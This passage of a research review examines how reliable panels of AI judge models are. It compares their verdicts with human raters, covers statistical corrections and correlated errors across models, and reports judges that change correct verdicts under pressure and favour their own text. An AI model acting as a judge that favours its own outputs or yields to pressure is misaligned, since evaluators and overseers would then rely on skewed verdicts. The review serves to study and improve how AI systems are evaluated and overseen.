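Judge models can also change their verdicts without any new evidence. *Jagged Judges* (2026) pressured judges to do so on texts with known labels. At most levels of pressure, 56% to 63% of the changes were from right to wrong.

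A fair test would compare discussion with three alternatives that use the same amount of computation: a vote on the same judges' first verdicts, private reconsideration by each judge, and a single model that reads all the judges' reasons. The test could also give one judge information that the others lack. In some debates this would be a source that disproves a debater's statistic, and in others an equally confident objection that is false. Supporters of discussion would expect the true objection to persuade the other judges far more often than the false one, while critics would expect little difference.

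## The case for checking every panel against people

A panel can agree and still be wrong, whether it decides by discussion or by vote. Measurement experts distinguish reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or another judge makes it, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid, and buying two more of the same scale won't reveal the error. On this view, agreement among judge models is evidence of reliability only, so every panel needs to be checked against human judgments.

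### Four judges and two clinicians

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) compared a panel of judge models with doctors. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations, then had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reply to each. A good reply would point out that information was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question, while a bad one would give confident advice anyway. The same four models then judged all 200 replies.

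The judges agreed with each other fairly well, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.65. Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the replies without knowing the judges' verdicts or which model wrote each reply. One clinician approved 52% of them and the other 70%, while the judges approved between 66% and 84%. All four judges were significantly more permissive than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the more lenient one.

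Combining the judges did little to fix this. The table shows each method's kappa with the two clinicians:

| Method | Stricter clinician | More lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of the four approve | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three approve | 0.39 | 0.33 |
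| All four approve | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Grok alone did about as well as any combination. The apparent improvement from requiring unanimity comes mostly from making a lenient panel stricter. Measured against the stricter clinician, the unanimity rule wrongly approved 8 replies and wrongly rejected 3; against the lenient one, it wrongly approved 5 and wrongly rejected 9. The best rule therefore depends on which clinician is right, and with only 50 replies, all of these kappas are imprecise.

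All four judges approved 31 of the 50 replies, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those 31. But the two clinicians also disagreed with each other on about a quarter of all 50 replies.

The study has other weaknesses. Afrasyab founded the company that paid for it and served as a third rater, although the figures above exclude those ratings. Some test items were also flawed, because 14 of the 33 distinct messages behind the 50 replies still contained enough information for an answer after the cut.

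### Which people?

The quality of a human reference depends on the people who supply it. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, the set of news summaries on which Qian and colleagues tested BT-sigma. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) rated the same 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

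Narayanan used one judge model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, to rate the same summaries. Depending on the criterion, its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well. Each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. On coherence, the reliability of the group's average was 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts, so both groups would have passed a reliability check. A better judge wouldn't have helped either. Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times as large raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with the crowdworkers near zero. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

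The crowdworkers seem to have been measuring something else. Their ratings depended partly on which news article was summarized, but not detectably on which of the 16 systems wrote the summary. Similarly, people rating a debate might give both sides high marks whenever the topic is interesting. Their ratings could be very consistent and still be useless for checking a panel that ranks debaters. An evaluator can test for this by checking whether the human ratings differ between debaters.

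Narayanan does not identify the cause. The experts saw each other's first scores before rating a second time, so the procedure may matter as much as the expertise. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of older models. Still, a report that a panel "agrees with people" means little unless it describes who those people were and how they rated.

### How pooled ratings flatter a judge

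Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one before comparing a judge's rating with it. Suppose three people give an argument a 2, a 3 and a 4. The median is 3, so a judge that also gives it a 3 matches the combined human rating, even though no two people agreed.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured this effect on three software tasks. In one, six people had rated 400 messages in which programmers described changes to their code. On how well the messages explained the reason for a change, GPT-4 had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 with the median human rating, while the people had an alpha of 0.69 with each other, which made GPT-4 seem better than a person. When the researchers gave people the same kind of target, by comparing each person with the median of the other five, the human alpha rose to 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's.

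Another distortion appears when researchers look only at the items people disagree about. Choosing items because their human ratings conflict guarantees low human agreement, but it doesn't lower the judge's agreement in the same way. On the most disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo beat the human comparison by 0.43. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to pick the disputed summaries, that person also appeared to be better than human, by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same test was smaller, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

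Newer judges did no better overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several judges each beat the best judge from the original studies in at most four of nine comparisons. Both multi-judge systems matched the human comparison on code readability, but one did worse than chance on conciseness. Both ran on a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, and might have done better with a stronger one.

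The fair way to test a debate panel is to compare it with one person, measuring both against the remaining people. He et al. also advise researchers to publish every individual rating and keep people involved in disputed cases.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published a method for auditing judge models. According to Lagonsin's report *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), the first of its three parts is to run the judge several times on the same text and measure how much the scores vary. The second is to compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa, so that a lenient judge doesn't look accurate just because most of the texts are acceptable.

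The last part is to use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by running at least two different models on the same text. Google calls judge models "subjective models with their own distinct biases" and suggests that comparing them can help a team notice a deteriorating judge without immediate human review. If two judges that used to agree begin to differ, at least one has probably changed. But if they keep agreeing, they may both be wrong, so this part can't replace the second.

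### Correcting a panel with a few human verdicts

Human verdicts can also correct a panel's results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the approach as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for it statistically, where most earlier work tried to build better judges. The method, prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. In its simplest form, it is

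corrected rate = panel's rate on all items + (human rate − panel's rate on the labelled items)

Suppose a panel scores 2,000 debates and picks a certain model as the winner in 60% of them. People then judge 200 of those debates, chosen at random. They pick the model in 54% of the 200, while the panel had picked it in 62% of the same 200. The panel is therefore about 8 points too generous, and the corrected win rate is

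60% + (54% − 62%) = 52%

The estimate is also more precise than one based on the human verdicts alone. If the panel and the people disagreed on 24 of the 200 debates, its margin of error is about 5 points either way, compared with about 7 for the people alone. Without the panel, people would have to judge about 390 debates to reach the same precision.

If the panel's verdicts have little to do with the human ones, this formula can do worse than ignoring the panel. The usual remedy is to give the panel a weight, λ:

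corrected rate = human rate + λ × (panel's rate on all items − panel's rate on the labelled items)

A weight of 1 gives 52% again, and a weight of 0 gives the human figure of 54%. The evaluator chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings built from pairwise choices, including cases where the evaluator decides along the way which pairs to show people.

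An uncorrected biased judge can make results look precise when they are wrong. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), when the judge was substantially biased, 90% confidence intervals based on its raw verdicts never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

Using human labels to correct judges' biases can also reduce error more than adding judges. In the programming experiment by Jain and colleagues, the best way of combining 14 judges still had a largest error of 2.8 percentage points. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that modelling each judge's bias with five human-labelled datasets cut the largest error to 1.2 points.

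A different correction uses the judge's two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models:

corrected rate = (panel's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is how often the panel picks the model when people do, and specificity is how often it rejects the model when people do. In the example, sensitivity is 104/108, or 0.963, and specificity is 72/92, or 0.783. The corrected rate is 0.383/0.746, or about 51%, close to the other method's answer. If the panel is barely better than chance, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in sensitivity or specificity produce large errors in the result.

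Reusing one debater's correction for another is risky because the panel may overrate them by different amounts. Suppose the panel gives debater A a win rate of 60% and debater B 56%, but their true rates are 52% and 55%. An evaluator who subtracted A's 8-point error from both would get 52% and 48%, and would wrongly rank A above B.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions. A correction based on one model's answers produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The judges were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. An evaluator therefore needs human verdicts on each debater, at least until there is evidence that the panel treats them alike.

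All of these methods correct an average. They can show that a model wins 52% of its debates instead of 60%, but not which individual verdicts the panel got wrong.

### How much human work a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far any correction of this kind can reduce the need for human labels. The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many items the judge scores, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

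1 / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, for example, 100 human labels are worth at most 133. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge misgrades 100 of the 1,000 answers. If the judge accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, half of its rejections are mistakes. The correlation between its verdicts and the correct grades is only 0.44, and with its help 100 human labels are worth at most about 125. Even if the judge caught every wrong answer and its 100 errors were all right answers it rejected, they would be worth only 180.

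The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every score is either right or wrong. A similar limit holds for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- People label a random sample of the items.
- The correction is right on average and uses no information about which kinds of question the judge gets wrong.
- The judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. This is a fair description of a judge evaluating a stronger model if judging an answer is about as hard as writing one.

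The limit is looser when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed to a quarter. In tests on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, judges that gave right-or-wrong verdicts cut the labels needed by more than half only when they were leading models of the time judging the much weaker Llama-2-7b.

The last assumption often fails for debates. The theorem would treat a debater's win rate as its accuracy, and win rates are often near 50%, while a useful panel agrees with people more often than that. The factor of two then isn't guaranteed, but the general formula still applies. If two debaters win equally often and the panel's errors favour neither, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus 1:

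| Panel's agreement with people | Most that 100 human verdicts can be worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 119 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 90% | 278 |

So a panel can save more than half of the human work only if it agrees with people on more than about 85% of debates. On MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4 came close to halving the work for some chatbots but never did. Today's judges are much stronger, but this helps only if they also agree with people more often, and Subramanian found no such improvement on ratings of helpfulness.

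A judge weaker than the models it scores can even reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B get all of those right, plus some of the others, for totals of 85% and 90%. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches its own, so on the questions it gets wrong, it marks right answers as errors and wrong answers as correct. A therefore scores 95% and B scores 90%, although B is better. The same could happen in a debate if one debater is right about facts that the judges get wrong.

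### People as a flawed standard

Defenders of judge models reply that people are a poor standard too. Zheng and colleagues noted that human ratings are expensive, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that they are too slow for evaluations that run continuously, such as those used during a model's training.

People also disagree, so a second group may not reproduce the first group's results. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on the decisions of European executives, calls human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks but concedes that another group of experts would have produced different numbers. Testing a new model later would mean repeating the whole study, because the researchers lose access to the experts.

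Human ratings have biases too. The SummEval crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar marks on every criterion, even when its quality varied between them. Dorner and colleagues point out that their mathematics applies equally to poorly instructed crowdworkers, whose verdicts would also need correcting against better verdicts.

The objection about cost is strongest when an evaluator needs results every hour, and weaker for a ranking of debaters published a few times a year. For such a ranking, a few hundred human verdicts may be enough to correct thousands of verdicts from the panel.

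Disagreement is a harder problem because there may be no single right verdict to recover. Afrasyab suggests that the two clinicians may have followed different but equally defensible policies. One is to ask for the missing details before giving any advice, and the other is to give conditional advice while admitting the uncertainty. The correction based on error rates assumes that people agree or that some rule has settled their differences, so the evaluator still has to choose a policy. Using only judge models doesn't avoid that choice. GPT-5.5 approved 84% of the replies, which made it more lenient than either clinician, and nobody had deliberately chosen that standard.

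## Do different models make different mistakes?

All four judges in Afrasyab's medical test were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and combining their votes did little to correct this. Voting removes only the mistakes that most of the judges avoid, so a panel helps less the more often its judges are wrong about the same items.

### Effective votes

Shared error can be measured on a set of items with a human reference. Each judge gets a list with a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, and the lists are correlated for each pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's, while at 1 both are wrong on exactly the same items.

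Suppose two judges each misjudge 30% of debates. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same debate 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, both misjudge it 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.391 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 17%, of the time.

Effective votes turn the average correlation r into a number of independent judges. Suppose that k judges' errors all have the same variance σ², and that every pair has correlation r. The average of their errors then has variance

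σ² (1 + (k − 1) r) / k

The average of n independent judges' errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where neighbours often give similar answers and so tell a pollster less than strangers would. With r = 0.391, three judges are worth 1.68 independent votes, five are worth 1.95 and nine are worth 2.18. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, so a panel with this correlation is never worth more than about 2.6 votes.

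The formula describes how much variation averaging removes. It doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how accurate the judges are.

### Nine judges on four tasks

The correlation of 0.391 comes from Kohli, whose panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for a change between two situations. A hundred people labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

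The judges also completed 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Of the four tasks, this one has the format closest to picking the winner of a debate.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Panel if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
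| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |

The panel beat the best judge only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so voting gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random. The best judge was Qwen on MNLI and Claude on SNLI.

Kohli estimated what independent judges would have achieved by simulating votes from each judge's error rates, calculated separately for items that people found easy, medium and hard. Separating the items matters because judges that all do worse on hard items will share some errors for that reason alone. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten difficulty levels instead of three.

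All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. Unanimous errors were more common than they would be with independent judges this accurate, who would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

The weighting methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent voting. On MNLI, weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy by 0.2 points, while the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors, lowered it by 1.3. A less stable method that accounted for correlations between the judges' errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

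Rewording the prompt, listing the labels in a different order and adding randomness barely changed the number of effective votes. Step-by-step reasoning, which had helped most of Soumik's single judges, lowered that number to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. The judges' reasoning apparently led them to the same wrong answers more often.

### Why other measures give higher counts

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran a larger version of this experiment with 32 mostly newer models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They used the same three sentence datasets and counted effective votes in three ways:

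| What the measure compares | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared right-or-wrong errors (Kohli's measure) | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| The panel's split and people's split | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety in how judges depart from people's split | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The second measure replaces the single correct answer with the percentages of people who chose each label. It gives the number of randomly chosen people whose votes would match those percentages as closely as the panel's votes do. Suppose people split 60–30–10 over three labels. The expected squared distance between one random person's vote and that split is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54. For the vote shares of m random people, it is 0.54/m.

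Now suppose every judge on a panel picks the most popular label. The squared distance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26, so the panel is worth 0.54/0.26, about 2.1 people. By Kohli's measure, though, none of the judges made an error. A panel scores higher on the second measure when it reproduces people's disagreement, so that measure is more useful for predicting how a debate would divide an audience than for naming a winner.

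The third measure replaces r in a formula like Kohli's with the average *squared* correlation. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, which raises the count. With 32 judges and every correlation at 0.5, Kohli's formula gives 1.9 votes and the squared version gives 3.7. On MNLI, this change alone raised the count from 1.97 to 3.54, although the judges' answers and errors were the same. Measuring how far judges departed from the split in people's labels, instead of whether they were right or wrong, raised it to 4.23. One reason is that two judges who pick different wrong labels no longer count as making the same mistake. Finally, converting the result into a number of people gave 4.24.

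Variety doesn't guarantee a better result. Li and colleagues constructed a four-judge example in which variety rose by 14% while the panel moved further from the human split. Kohli's measure is the most relevant for a panel that gives every judge an equal vote, because equal votes can't cancel errors the judges share. The third measure is more useful for showing how much an evaluator might gain by choosing judges differently.

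Adding more judges of the same kind would help little on the second measure. Going from 32 to 64 judges would add the equivalent of 0.04 to 0.12 people.

Newer models also seem to share more errors. The average correlation implied by the effective votes was about 0.49 on MNLI for the 32 judges, compared with 0.39 for Kohli's nine. On AlphaNLI it was 0.48 compared with 0.33. Li and colleagues had more models from each company, which may explain part of the increase.

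### Why better models share more errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had already found this pattern in a much larger survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

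Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. Even after allowing for these factors, Kim and colleagues found that two accurate models from different companies tended to share more wrong answers than two weaker ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

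similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This measure resembles Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from each model's accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, for a total chance agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice.

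Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They found that similarity rose with accuracy and warned that this could undermine juries of models.

Neither team established the cause. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the trend and that it was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. Better models may also make fewer careless mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions where one wrong answer is especially plausible. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because strong models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

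Tempting wrong answers can lead many models to the same mistake and make a majority vote wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on law exam questions, and those that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

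A group of strong models can do better than a group of weak ones even if the strong models share more errors. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which companies used models to rank applicants. The companies made the best hires when each used a recent model. Those models shared more errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### Choosing judges that differ

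Choosing models from different companies makes their mistakes only slightly less similar. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective votes to 1.93.

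Lowering the correlation between two models' errors may hardly reduce how often both accept a false statement. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

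The share of items that both judges get wrong depends on their error rates p and q as well as on the correlation:

both wrong = pq + r √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

If two judges are each wrong 25% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of cases both get wrong from 13.0% to 11.1%. Keeping r at 0.36 but cutting each judge's error rate to 20% lowers that share to 9.8%. Choosing a less accurate judge for the sake of variety can therefore easily increase shared errors.

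A better approach is to check which judges share errors. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, on the three sentence datasets and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They then tried every way of replacing one or two members. In all eight combinations of panel size and dataset, some replacement raised both accuracy and variety (the third measure above). Among the panels that were more accurate than the original, the most varied one improved variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

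The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Several of the top judges were redundant because they made similar mistakes. On MNLI, for example, the seven best judges were about a point less accurate together than the five best.

These gains are probably overstated. Li and colleagues tested each panel on the same items they used to choose it, and they searched thousands of panels for each case. With that many candidates, some will look better by luck, and a gain of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000. An evaluator who copies the method should choose the panel using one set of debates and test it on another.

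### Separating quality from shared bias

If every available judge has the same bias, choosing different judges won't remove it. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to remove it from the scores afterwards, without human labels. They assume that a score depends on the text's quality and on hidden influences that affect several judges at once, such as a liking for long answers. For numerical scores, CARE works roughly like this:

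1. It measures how the judges' scores rise and fall together.
2. It separates links between particular judges from patterns that run through the panel.
3. It treats the strongest shared pattern as quality and the others as biases.
4. It weights the judges by how strongly their scores reflect the quality pattern.

With panels of small open models, CARE beat the other methods on all six datasets of numerical scores. Its error was 13% lower than a majority vote's on average, and up to 27% lower on a single dataset. On the dataset drawn from peer reviews of research papers, which are closer to arguments than most test material, its error was 14% lower than a simple average's. One of the patterns it classed as a bias there was associated with longer reviews.

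CARE's gains are the strongest evidence against the view that better aggregation can't help. Kohli argued that methods like CARE face the same limit as other aggregation methods, but did not test this claim. But CARE achieved its gains with weaker judges, and leading models may share biases that are less obvious.

CARE's weak point is the third step. If length affects all the judges more than quality does, CARE will treat length as quality. Shin and Sala, who had both worked on CARE, later proved in *VoirDire* (2026) that scores alone can't always distinguish quality from other influences on the judges. Suppose that quality and confident tone affect the scores equally strongly and in unrelated ways. Swapping the two labels then leaves the predicted pattern of scores unchanged, however many texts the judges score.

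Their solution, VoirDire, changes a text in a way that shouldn't affect its quality, for example by adding formatting or cutting repetition. The same judges score both versions, and VoirDire reduces the influence of whatever made their scores change. On Chatbot Arena, it matched people's preferences 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the better of two versions of CARE and 51.7% for a majority vote. In the same tests, CARE did no better than a majority vote on three of 12 datasets. Shin and Sala chose VoirDire's rewrites and settings on a separate validation set, an advantage that the majority vote didn't have.

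An evaluator of debates would first have to decide which features shouldn't count. Headings and bullet points are easy to rule out, but tone is harder because making a speech calmer may change how persuasive it is, and persuasiveness is part of rhetorical quality.

Some shared mistakes can be detected without labels or rewrites. Gorbett and colleagues paired each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two judges each accept both statements, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. The equivalent for a debate would be to ask separately whether each side won.

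### Agreement without accuracy

An A/B test compares two versions of a web page by showing each to a random group of visitors. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash screenshots from 330 past tests and asked which version had won. The model voted 16 to 20 times on each test, with the order of the screenshots balanced. Its verdicts matched the recorded winners only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.14.

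On about half of these tests, Dooskin also ran a second prompt and a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each set-up, 16 votes were worth between 1.9 and 2.6 independent ones, which isn't surprising because they all came from the same model. Flash and Pro agreed much more with each other (a kappa of 0.74) than either did with the real outcomes (about 0.2). On all 34 tests where each model's votes were unanimous, the two models picked the same version.

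These effective vote counts are not directly comparable with Kohli's, because Dooskin correlated the judges' votes, not their errors. By Dooskin's measure, a panel of perfect judges would count as a single vote, since its members would always agree. But these judges' accuracy was close to chance, so shared correct answers can explain little of their agreement.

People also tended to make the same mistakes. Dooskin asked 15 experienced practitioners to predict the results of 50 tests. They agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.53) but did no better than chance, and their 15 votes were equivalent to only about 1.8 independent votes. Dooskin suggests that experts and models have absorbed the same conventional wisdom about which pages sell.

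Dooskin's company sells this kind of prediction, a conflict of interest that the paper declares, although the findings are hardly favorable to its product. All the models also came from Google. There is still a clear risk for debates, because a panel may be unanimous when every judge has learned the same popular opinion about the topic, as well as when one side argued better.

### From labels to arguments

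Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a judge picks one of a few labels, and researchers count any answer that differs from the reference as an error. In a debate, a verdict that most people disagree with may still be reasonable. If several judges give that verdict, their "errors" will be correlated even though none of them has made a mistake.

Ambiguous items might account for some of the judges' shared errors. In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 were among the third that people disagreed about most. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's "wrong" answer. Even people who answer independently share errors when an item is ambiguous. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human labels, and these panels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

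Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation between models, however. The human figures imply an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, while the models' correlations on the same datasets were between 0.33 and 0.39. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The A/B tests also suggest that ambiguity isn't the full explanation, because visitors' behaviour decided the winner, at least in the roughly half of tests with a statistically significant result.

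The closest of these tasks to scoring arguments is probably Kim and colleagues' task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Like an argument score, each rating was a number that depended on judgment. The researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If errors in argument scores were equally correlated, three judges would be equivalent to 1.3 independent votes, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 1.5.

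That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the human ratings contain errors too. An unusually harsh human rating, for example, makes both models look too generous. If two models' errors are independent and the human ratings are as noisy as each model's, subtracting the same human ratings from both models' scores makes their measured errors correlate at 0.5. This could be a serious problem for arguments, since even the two annotators who agreed most in the study by Wachsmuth and colleagues had an alpha of only 0.51 on overall quality.

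Debate judges might differ more than these results suggest, because a debate can be scored on many criteria and judges may weigh them differently. Chang's three judges all came from OpenAI, yet they named the same winner on only three of ten sets of topic scores. Some of that disagreement was probably noise, which makes errors less correlated without making the judges better.

An evaluator can measure the correlation between two judges' errors on the debates that the panel will judge. Kohli's estimates stabilized after 200 to 300 items, so the human verdicts collected to correct a panel's win rates could also be used for this. To keep human noise from inflating the correlation, the evaluator can split each debate's human raters into two groups, then subtract the first group's average from one judge's score and the second group's average from the other's. The two errors then contain different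 people's noise, so on average they vary together only if the judges share errors, or if both groups of people share a bias that the judges lack.

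## Do judges favour text from their own model family?

Shared errors do little harm to a ranking if they affect both debaters equally. A judge that regularly overrates one debater does more harm, and the obvious judges to check for this are the debater's own model and others from the same family. But a judge that often votes for its own text isn't necessarily biased, because strong models often write the better text.

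### Two early explanations

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, one of its own and one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote them. In a separate prompt, it had to say which one it had written. GPT-4 got this right 73.5% of the time.

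The researchers could detect self-preference without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 picks its own over GPT-4's 55% of the time. If both judged quality the same way, the two figures would add up to 100%, whichever model wrote better summaries. Here they add up to 125%, so the judges differ in a way that favours their own text. In the experiment, the total was above 100% for every pair of models.

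Panickssery and colleagues tested whether recognition causes the preference by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models did so with more than 90% accuracy, and their self-preference rose in proportion. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition is the cause.

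Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text that is easy for them to predict. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the words in a text. Judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so this could produce self-preference even if the judge doesn't recognise the text as its own.

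If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, the main risk for a panel is a model judging itself. But if they favour text that is predictable to them, a judge may favour any debater that writes as it does, including other models from its family.

Later results don't settle the matter. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) tested a larger and more varied set of models and found no general self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges mark answers against lists of requirements and measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the answers that judges found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one. For answers that judges recognised as their own, the coding ratio was 1.88, which fits the recognition explanation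 better.

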